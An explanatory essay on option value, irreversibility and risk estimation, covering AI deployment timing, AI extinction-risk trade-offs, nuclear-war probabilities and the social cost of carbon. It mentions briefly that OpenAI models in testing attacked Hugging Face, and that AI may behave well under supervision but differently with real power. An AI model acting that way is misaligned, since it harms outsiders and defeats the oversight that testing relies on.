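Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why an irreversible loss matters even to people who don't mind taking risks. They considered an owner deciding whether to develop a natural area. The owner cannot restore the wilderness after building on it, but an owner who waits can still build later, perhaps after learning what the land is worth. Waiting therefore has an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently, also in 1974.

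Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150 in the second. Deploying it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5. If society waits one period and researchers learn whether the technology is safe, it gives up the first 10 and deploys only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An analyst who compared only deploying now (worth 5) with never deploying (worth 0) would recommend deploying now and overlook waiting, the best option.

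The advantage of waiting disappears if people can learn the truth only by deploying. Society would know no more after waiting, and deploying then would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15. Society would do better to give the technology up, so waiting is worth 0, compared with 5 for deploying now.

| Plan | When people learn the truth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, no way back | Too late to act | 5 |
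| Wait one period | During the wait, from research | 9 |
| Wait one period | Only after deployment | 0 |
| Deploy now to a tenth of users, no way back for them | After one period, from the trial | 8.6 |
| Deploy now, with the power to withdraw in time | After one period, from use | 19 |

These results depend on the assumed 10% chance of the loss. If the chance is below about 7%, deploying now beats waiting even when research would reveal the truth, because the benefit lost by waiting through the first period outweighs the danger. If it is above about 13% and only deployment can reveal the truth, the best plan is never to deploy, and a policy of waiting until it is safe amounts to a permanent ban.

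The trial in the fourth row is an attractive compromise if a tenth of the users are enough to expose the danger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to adoption. A trial on a tenth of users would then have only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the danger, and its value in this example would drop to 0.5. The best plan would be to deploy to about 86% of users at once, but its value of 5.3 is hardly more than that of full deployment.

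### Can people learn about AI without deploying it?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and finds that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu also signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for work on safety protocols during the pause, on the assumption that six months of research would teach people something.

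Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks become apparent only when people use AI. If society can also withdraw the technology, he finds that it should often adopt faster, even when it expects a loss at first. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 40 per period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance that AI is harmful is below 25%. If one period of use reveals whether AI is harmful and society can then withdraw it, the limit rises to 40%, because society can use what it learns to avoid damage in the next period. When adoption is irreversible, Gans also finds a reason to hold back, though some early adoption can still be worthwhile for what it teaches.

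People who expect AI to escape human control usually think that research can reduce the danger, but that deployment would reveal a failure only when it was too late to correct. Growiec and Prettner take this view.

Each side seems right about different harms. Laboratory tests can't show how chatbots affect a generation of schoolchildren, but a school can stop using them. Specialists can test whether a model can help design a pathogen before it is released, and a mistake might be irreversible. Loss of control is the hardest case, because good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how a system would behave with real power. Laboratory testing can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI models that were still in testing attacked Hugging Face.

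Option value fairly clearly favors waiting before publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers for some months, watch what people do with it, and then decide whether to publish. Waiting delays researchers and small firms that need the weights themselves, and it gains little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model.

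### Delay can be irreversible too

A death from cancer in the year before a cure arrives is as irreversible as a death in an accident. The worked example includes this loss in the benefit of 10 that society gives up by waiting. If the first period's benefit were 15 instead, because the technology would save people who would die during the delay, deploying now would be worth 10, compared with 9 for waiting. Economic growth lost during a delay may also never be recovered, since an economy that resumes its old growth rate after a pause remains permanently smaller than it would have been.

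Precautions can also be irreversible. A country that replaces its coal plants early cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), pointed out that such sunk costs are a reason to wait, while the build-up of pollution is a reason to act early.

Suppose a country is considering a programme that costs 40 and has an even chance of preventing damage of 100, depending on how sensitive the climate is. Acting now is worth 50 − 40 = 10. If the country could learn the climate's sensitivity first and act later with equal effect, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30. But if carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime and late action prevents only 50 of the damage, waiting is worth 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 5, so the country should act now.

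"Wait and see" is an argument for caution about AI, because waiting holds back a new hazard. Opponents of emission cuts use the same argument against caution about the climate, where waiting lets an existing hazard grow. A pause on AI is easier to reverse than building a power station, because a government can lift it, but nobody can recover the lost time, and a rival country may have used it to get ahead.

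### How much extinction risk would the benefits justify?

If the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero, people have to decide how much of it to accept in return for AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, examines this trade-off (a journal version appeared in 2024). The working paper begins with a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones describes the risk figure as "completely made up" and uses it only to show how the trade-off works.

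Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, from roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. As people get richer, another increase in consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the value rises. With these figures, society should stop when it reaches 10.

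How long people should run the AI depends on η, the measure of risk aversion that also appears in Weitzman's formula. With η = 1 (logarithmic utility), the value of life rises so slowly that they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year rather than 1%, they should stop once the value of life reaches 5. It is already higher than that, so they should not start at all.

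Jones then treats the danger as a single gamble taken when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that people should accept, including in an extreme case where AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
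|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however much people consume. On these assumptions, Americans are already fairly close to that ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble. The ceiling applies to each year separately, so longer lives can still add value by adding years. In this model, the discount rate and the death rate together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving the death rate cuts that to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable and would by itself justify a 25% risk.

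Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With η = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction then destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones admits that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, and for them all these figures are too high.

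He also notes that delaying AI may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) added such a pause to the model in a commentary on *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and reported that a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter result. They compare a world in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and either raises growth to 30% or kills everyone immediately. With η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, people should accept the gamble only if the extinction risk is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the closing discussion give 0.28%.) At the same discount rate, the limit is 45% if η is 1 and about 0.001% if η is 2. Lowering the discount rate to 0.2% cuts the limit to 0.08% if η is 1.5, but raises it to 88% if η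 is 1.

At η = 2, Jones's limit of 4.9% is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, so risk aversion cannot explain the gap. Most of it comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when people have only enough to subsist, and their results imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level, probably because they measure consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. With η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value of 6 in their calculation and changing nothing else raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

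They also leave out the benefit of longer lives. They reply that AI is far more dangerous than the other extinction risks it might reduce, such as pandemics and asteroids, but the benefit Jones describes comes from preventing ordinary deaths, which are much more common. Their better objection is that humanity should fear extinction more than individuals fear death, because a person who dies usually leaves others behind.

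People who think AI will arrive whatever economists recommend still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. He then assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, or about $13,000 per American, even if nobody cares about future generations.

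Jones ran 10 million simulations varying these assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low and the spending achieved little. His estimate of what money can achieve is a guess, and no country has tried to spend even 1% of its output on AI safety. The money also couldn't be recovered if the danger proved imaginary. Still, the calculation shows that a 1% risk, which many people would call small, can justify a very large budget if somebody knows how to reduce that risk.

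### Rules for when probabilities are missing

All these calculations need a probability. Under deep uncertainty, some people prefer a rule that works without one, the best known being the precautionary principle. Under the cautious version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad argument for doing nothing but doesn't specify how much a government should do. Stronger versions require the developer to prove that a technology is safe. The 2023 pause letter, which the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* treats as an application of the principle, called for systems that are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

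Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution. Neither a developer releasing an AI model nor a government banning it can prove that its choice is safe. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually considered the dangers of only one option.

Maximin is a more precise rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-period example, the worst result of deploying is 20 − 150 = −130 and the worst result of never deploying is 0, so maximin rules out the technology. This holds even if the chance of the loss is one in a billion. The result also depends on which outcomes people list. If a plague causing a loss of 200 might occur without the technology, and the technology would certainly prevent it, maximin requires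 deployment.

A related rule, minimax regret, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. If the possible loss were only 30, deploying a harmful technology would give a result of −10, which is 10 worse than rejecting it, while rejecting a safe one would miss a gain of 20. Minimax regret then favours deployment, but maximin still rules it out. With the original loss of 150, both rules favour rejection.

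Sunstein returned to the subject in *Maximin* (2020), where he considers the maximin rule generally terrible for regulators because it sacrifices likely benefits to avoid unlikely harms. He allows exceptions when the worst case is so bad, or so likely, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also justify preventing it. Maximin can add something to that analysis when the distribution of harm has a fat tail or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein urges caution if removing the danger would be very expensive or eliminate the chance of a very large gain, which he calls a "miracle" and regards as the mirror image of a worst case.

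Sunstein's conditions for using maximin fit particular measures better than whole technologies. Keeping AI systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons fits them well, since the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can credibly estimate its probability, and the lost benefit is probably small. Testing a model before publishing its weights fits for similar reasons. Scientists can attach probabilities to much of the damage from carbon emissions, so governments need maximin mainly for the most extreme climate outcomes. A permanent ban on superintelligence is a much harder case, because it might also deprive the world of one of Sunstein's "miracles".

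## Nuclear war and carbon emissions: what records and models show

Analysts have more data for estimating the risks of nuclear weapons and carbon emissions than those of AI. For nuclear war, they have eight decades of history and a list of incidents that might have started one. For carbon emissions, they have measurements of past warming, from which they can work out how much warming another tonne of emissions will cause. Both bodies of evidence have gaps, since nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is or how bad climate change could get.

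### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest way to turn this history into a probability is a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. The base rate for these 81 years is zero, but it would be reckless to conclude that the risk is zero too. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has not happened in N years, the chance that it happens next year is

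1 / (N + 2)

For N = 81 this is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

The rule follows from two assumptions. Every year has the same chance p of a nuclear attack, and before looking at the record we treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. (Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior.) Quiet years are more likely if p is low, so each one multiplies the weight we give to any value of p by 1 − p. After 81 of them, the weights follow the curve

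f(p) = 82(1 − p)⁸¹

and the average of p under this curve is 1/83.

It is tempting to repeat the 1.2% for each of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − (82/83)⁷⁴ ≈ 59%

But this treats p as if we knew it to be 1.2%, when 1.2% is only the average of the many values that p might have. The full Bayesian calculation finds the chance of 74 more quiet years for each possible value of p and then averages those chances, which gives

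1 − 82/(82 + 74) ≈ 47%

A simpler case shows where the gap comes from. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 2.4%, its average is still 1.2%, but the risk by 2100 is only 42%, because there is a 50% chance that p is 0. Another way to see this is that each year without an attack lowers the estimate of p. If the world reached the end of 2100 without an attack, Laplace's rule would then give a yearly risk of about 0.6%, whereas the 59% is calculated with the yearly risk held at 1.2%.

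*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* gives other examples of this mistake. If the risk is a constant 5% a year, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6%. For someone who starts at 5% but lowers the estimate after each year without war, the chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the risk of nuclear war over 100 years is 76% if the yearly estimate stays fixed and 57% if the forecaster lowers it over time. Forecasts for a whole century may therefore be too high if forecasters calculated them by applying the same risk to every year.

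Both results also depend on the prior. Laplace's prior implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, before there is any record. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, because we usually know something before the count begins. It recommends starting from a relevant frequency, such as how often the two strongest powers have begun all-out wars, and uses 1 in 50 as an illustration. The table adds a more optimistic prior and the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1.

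| Prior | Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 81 quiet years | Chance by 2100, rate held constant | Chance by 2100, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 1.2% | 59% | 47% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 36% | 28% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 0.8% | 43% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors are both meant to be neutral, but they give estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war that differ by a factor of two. Someone who started with an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year would have barely changed it since 1945, because they already expected 81 years without nuclear war.

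The estimate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. Counting 1945 as a year with an attack doubles Laplace's estimate to 2.4%. But an analyst could reasonably start in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, because only one state had nuclear weapons before then. That gives 1.3%. All these figures are for any use of nuclear weapons in war, from one warhead fired at a ship to thousands fired at cities. A war large enough to be a global catastrophe is less likely.

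A low yearly risk of nuclear war can still be alarming if it persists. *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?*, a 2022 blog post, illustrates this with a scenario in which crises like that year's Russian nuclear alert recur over a few centuries while the number of nuclear powers grows. It ranks nuclear war far above rogue AI as a danger, partly because we already know nuclear weapons work.

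### Near misses

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so researchers study near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents and sorts the ways a nuclear war might begin into 14 scenarios. In 1983, for instance, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. In 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin.

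Such incidents are hard to interpret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov only helped calm the commander, and the submarine never came close to firing. Some experts think many of the listed incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that none since the Second World War did. Baum and colleagues decline to calculate a probability because it would take too much guesswork.

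Counting near misses does little to improve estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose there were 60 in 70 years and none led to war. Laplace's rule, applied to incidents instead of years, gives the next one a 1 in 62 chance of ending in war, which makes the yearly risk about 1.4%. A stricter historian who accepts only six of the incidents gets a 1 in 8 chance for each and a yearly risk of about 1.1%. More incidents mean more chances for war, but also more evidence that people can stop them from leading to war, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Knowing how people stopped each one is more informative. An alarm is fairly reassuring if three separate checks would have caught it, but not if the outcome depended on a single officer's judgement.

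### Histories that nobody survived

The quiet record may also mislead us because only survivors can look back on it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, all living historians would find a record without nuclear wars, however high the risk had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this survivor bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010).

The size of the bias depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose that in 1945 the yearly risk of such a war was equally likely to be 2% or zero. At 2%, the chance of 81 years without one is only 19%, so an ordinary calculation lowers the probability that the risk is 2% from 50% to 16%. If any war would have killed everybody, the argument from survivor bias is that the absence of war is no evidence, which leaves the probability at 50%. A war that killed five billion of today's eight billion people would leave three billion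 to notice it. If we then reason as though we were a random person among those alive in the possible histories of our world, the probability falls from 50% to about 28%.

Philosophers dispute whether people should reason like this. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. For nuclear war, the correction is probably small, because most researchers expect even a full-scale war to leave survivors.

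### Fault trees for accidental war

Engineers assess nuclear power stations using fault trees rather than counts of past meltdowns. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident down into the failures that would have to combine to cause it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents one for a war in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

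Their tree follows the American warning procedure. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates a missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If another type, such as radar, confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. They call a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president decides whether to launch, only if they are highly confident. Each year from 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences and either two Threat Assessment Conferences or none. There is no public record of an American Missile Attack Conference. False alarms have come from weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

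Suppose false alarms of type i occur xᵢ times a year, and each leads to war only if several further things go wrong, with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on. The yearly rate of accidental war is then

x = Σ xᵢ pᵢ₁ pᵢ₂ …

and the chance of at least one such war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values. They took the most likely chance of a Russian-American crisis to be 2% a year, from one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, and assumed that an unresolved signal from a single type of sensor could reach the leaders during a crisis.

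| When leaders might believe a false alarm | Median risk per year | Mean risk per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

These results aren't independent support for the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, because the model also uses that rule. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues start with the same flat prior for the chance that one would. After n alarms without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They know of only one alarm that made a leader explicitly consider a nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket. For n = 1, the formula gives a one in three chance of launching. That seems far too high, but one case is too few to rule it out.

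The data on false alarms are old because the American air defence command has released no rates since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures resemble American ones, and they leave out deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches. They check their results against the 37 years without an accidental war up to 2012, but that record is evidence only against models whose best estimate of the risk is above 8% a year. They advise readers to focus more on the ranges and trends than on any single figure.

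The tree is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one country did so, the risk would fall to 0.5%. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the risk. These comparisons still need political judgement, because a country that promised to keep its submarines away could exploit the promise for a surprise attack.

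Other estimates fall in the same broad range. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at about 1% a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters and estimates the risk at about 0.38% a year.

RAND, a research institute that also uses fault trees, noted in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistent way of assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Congress later called for a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes seven classes of scenario and nine methods but makes no estimate, because there is so little direct evidence. It concludes that analysts often have only experts'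 judgements to rely on, and that risk analysis can help more with narrower questions, such as how often to inspect a nuclear facility. The sequel, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism: Phase II* (2024), explains how analysts can multiply conditional probabilities along a scenario, as in a fault tree, and revise their beliefs after a false alarm.

### From past wars to extinction

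Estimates of the worst outcome, human extinction, differ far more. *Can a war cause human extinction?* extrapolates from the Correlates of War database, which covers combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, to a war that kills everybody. The resulting probability is about 6 in 100 trillion a year.

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* combines this number with another estimate, which multiplies three probabilities:

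- a 1.31% chance each year that a state uses a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food for everyone
- a one in a million chance that humanity then dies out.

The product is about 1 in 1.8 billion. The geometric mean of the two estimates is about 1 in 170 billion a year.

Toby Ord, by contrast, wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that nuclear war had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. Experts in forecasting studies have given higher figures. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but that hardly explains a more than millionfold gap.

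The low estimate has several weak steps. The Second World War killed 17.8 million combatants, less than 0.8% of humanity, so the extrapolation reaches more than a hundred times beyond the deadliest war in the data. In nearly all the wars, at most one side had nuclear weapons, though the 1999 war between India and Pakistan is an exception. A critic also objected that the method treats years as independent, although a world war lasts several years. The one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. It is a yearly extinction rate for species in general, and there is no reason it should equal the chance that humans die out after a worldwide famine. The choice of average also matters, since the ordinary mean of the two estimates is 47 times higher than the geometric mean.

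The formula for flawed arguments also applies here. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and Ord's figure is right, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100 million, or 1,700 times the published estimate.

Ord's figure may still be too high. Luke Oman, who co-wrote an influential study of nuclear winter, guessed the chance of extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 even after the largest war such studies usually consider. Combined with Rethink Priorities' 0.38%, this gives a yearly risk of at most 1 in 2.6 million. That result is also uncertain, because it multiplies one scientist's guess by a rough estimate.

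The first two steps of the low estimate imply a chance of about 1 in 1,800 each year that a nuclear war leaves the world without enough food. For expected deaths in this century, this number matters more than the estimate itself, because such a shortage would probably be a global catastrophe even if humanity survived it.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons would set cities on fire, and the heat could lift soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, recounts how the estimates changed. The first study, in 1983, used a one-dimensional model and found cooling of up to 35 °C in the middle latitudes. Later three-dimensional models give about 10 °C.

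Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting hunger in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022). They modelled how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows three of the six amounts.

| War | Soot | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
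| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all three, famine threatens far more people than the explosions kill. A country that stayed out of the war could still lose much of its population, which is one reason to count nuclear war as a worldwide risk.

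The amount of soot is very uncertain. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* adjusts the results of two rival groups of modellers and finds that their estimates of soot per unit of explosive power differ by a factor of almost 70. The groups disagree partly about how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

The death toll would also depend on how people behaved. The famine figures, including the estimate that 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people, assume that international trade stops and that farmers keep feeding some crops to animals. If countries instead shared food equally, people ate all the edible animal feed and households wasted nothing, the same amount of soot would still leave about 2,380 kilocalories per person per day, enough for everyone, and hardly anyone would starve. With 150 million tonnes, there would be only about 1,080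 kilocalories each, too few to live on, and some people would survive only because others got less. Australia would be better off than most countries because its output of major crops and fish would rise.

The National Academies examined the same chain of events in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), from the weapons through fires, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society. They found large gaps in knowledge and called for more research and systematic comparisons between models. They did not settle on a death toll. Xia's figure of 5 billion deaths is therefore a serious estimate for one severe scenario, not the expected result of every nuclear war.

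### Following one tonne of carbon dioxide

A tonne of carbon dioxide has a much more predictable effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. One tonne therefore adds about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. People now emit around 42 billion tonnes a year, and each year's emissions add roughly 0.02 °C.

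This near-proportionality is partly a coincidence. As carbon dioxide builds up in the air, each further tonne traps a little less heat, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted. The two effects roughly cancel, so a tonne emitted today warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 1990.

Scientists are less sure how much the temperature will eventually rise. They measure this by climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Panel's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The upper end matters especially because damage probably grows faster than temperature.

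Economists turn warming into losses with a damage function. In the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model, warming of T degrees above the pre-industrial level costs the world a share of its output equal to

D = 0.00347 × T²

This comes to 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming and 12.5% at 6 °C. The second figure is little more than an extrapolation, because no modern economy has experienced comparable warming. The world has warmed by roughly 6 °C since the last ice age.

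We can use the damage function to estimate roughly what a tonne of CO2 costs. The world is now about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and at the curve's current slope, another degree would cost about 1% of output per year. World output is around $115 trillion, so the 0.45 trillionths of a degree of warming from one tonne costs about 50 cents a year. If this loss lasts forever and grows with the economy at 1.5% a year, its value today depends on how much weight we give the future. It is about $14 if we discount future losses at 5% a year, $33 at 3% and $100 at 2%.

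### Deaths and dollars per tonne

Daniel Bressler calculated the deaths caused by carbon emissions, as well as the monetary damage, in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021). He added a relation between temperature and death rates to Nordhaus's model and estimated how many more people would die by 2100 because of one extra tonne emitted in 2020. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. His low estimate is negative, because milder winters might prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause, and his high estimate is three times the central one.

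The central estimate assumes emissions high enough to warm the world by about 4 °C by 2100. On a path with much lower emissions, an extra tonne causes about half as many deaths, since extra heat does less harm in a cooler world. Bressler counts only deaths caused directly by temperature, not those from floods, crop failures or wars.

The social cost of carbon is a broader measure, the present monetary value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Including deaths raised it from $37 to $258 in Bressler's model. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency settled on $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, with a range from $120 to $340 depending on the discount rate.

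Richard Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. The mean is $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The most common estimates are much lower, at $14 to $20. A long tail of very high estimates pulls up the mean. Studies new to the database average $172, compared with $109 for older ones.

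Uncertainty can raise the estimated cost of carbon emissions. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) added unpredictable economic growth to a model based on Nordhaus's, which raised the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2005 from about $10 to $17. The cost rose to $34 when they also included tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and irreversibly, as when an ice sheet melts. Other plausible assumptions about tipping points raised it to as much as $97. The events they modelled were bad but not catastrophic, so the case for a high carbon cost does not depend entirely on Weitzman's extreme outcomes.

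The United States no longer uses an official figure for the climate harm of a tonne of emissions in most decisions. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of federal agencies that had set one, withdrew its estimates and criticised the calculation as politicised and poorly based in science. In May the White House told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Most federal cost-benefit analyses now effectively treat the harm as zero. The size of the harm is uncertain, but that doesn't make zero the best estimate. Only 1.1% of the estimates in Tol's database suggest that an extra tonne does more good than harm.

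### Why the worst climate case stays disputed

Economists can estimate the harm of one tonne of carbon emissions because it changes a familiar world by a tiny amount. They have data on how heat affects harvests, work and death rates, and a tonne from a Chinese power station does the same harm as one from a German car. To describe the worst case, they would have to know what happens at temperatures their data don't cover, and how governments, farmers and armies would react.

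The two problems overlap, since the price of a tonne should include its contribution to a possible catastrophe. Tol gives less weight to very high estimates and none to those above about $3,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which he considers the most people could pay. A cap like this can determine the result of a fat-tailed calculation.

Simon Beard and colleagues argued in 2021 that nuclear winter offers a clear and credible mechanism for global catastrophe, while climate change does not. Baum replies that both have such a mechanism in their extreme forms. Extreme warming would make parts of the world too hot and humid for the human body, and an extreme nuclear winter would end normal farming. With enough preparation, people might still survive the warming by using air conditioning, and the nuclear winter by using heating and foods that grow without sunlight.

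Moderate forms of nuclear war and climate change are harder to judge. A war with a few dozen weapons, or warming of around 3 °C, would not by itself kill a large share of humanity. It could become a global catastrophe only through further events, for example if food shortages led to epidemics or wars. Nobody has seen such a chain of events on a global scale, so there are no data on how often one event leads to the next. Baum thinks much of the uncertainty about climate catastrophe lies in these moderate cases, which may also be more probable. He mentions runaway AI as an exception, because its catastrophic form would leave no way to adapt.

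Baum also argues that uncertainty makes climate change more likely to count as a global catastrophic risk. Suppose the median estimate of deaths from some hazard is 80 million, and a global catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths. If researchers are 95% sure that the true number is within a factor of ten of that estimate, the chance of a catastrophe is about 2.5%. If their uncertainty is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about 16%. More research might lower that chance, but nobody can assume it will.

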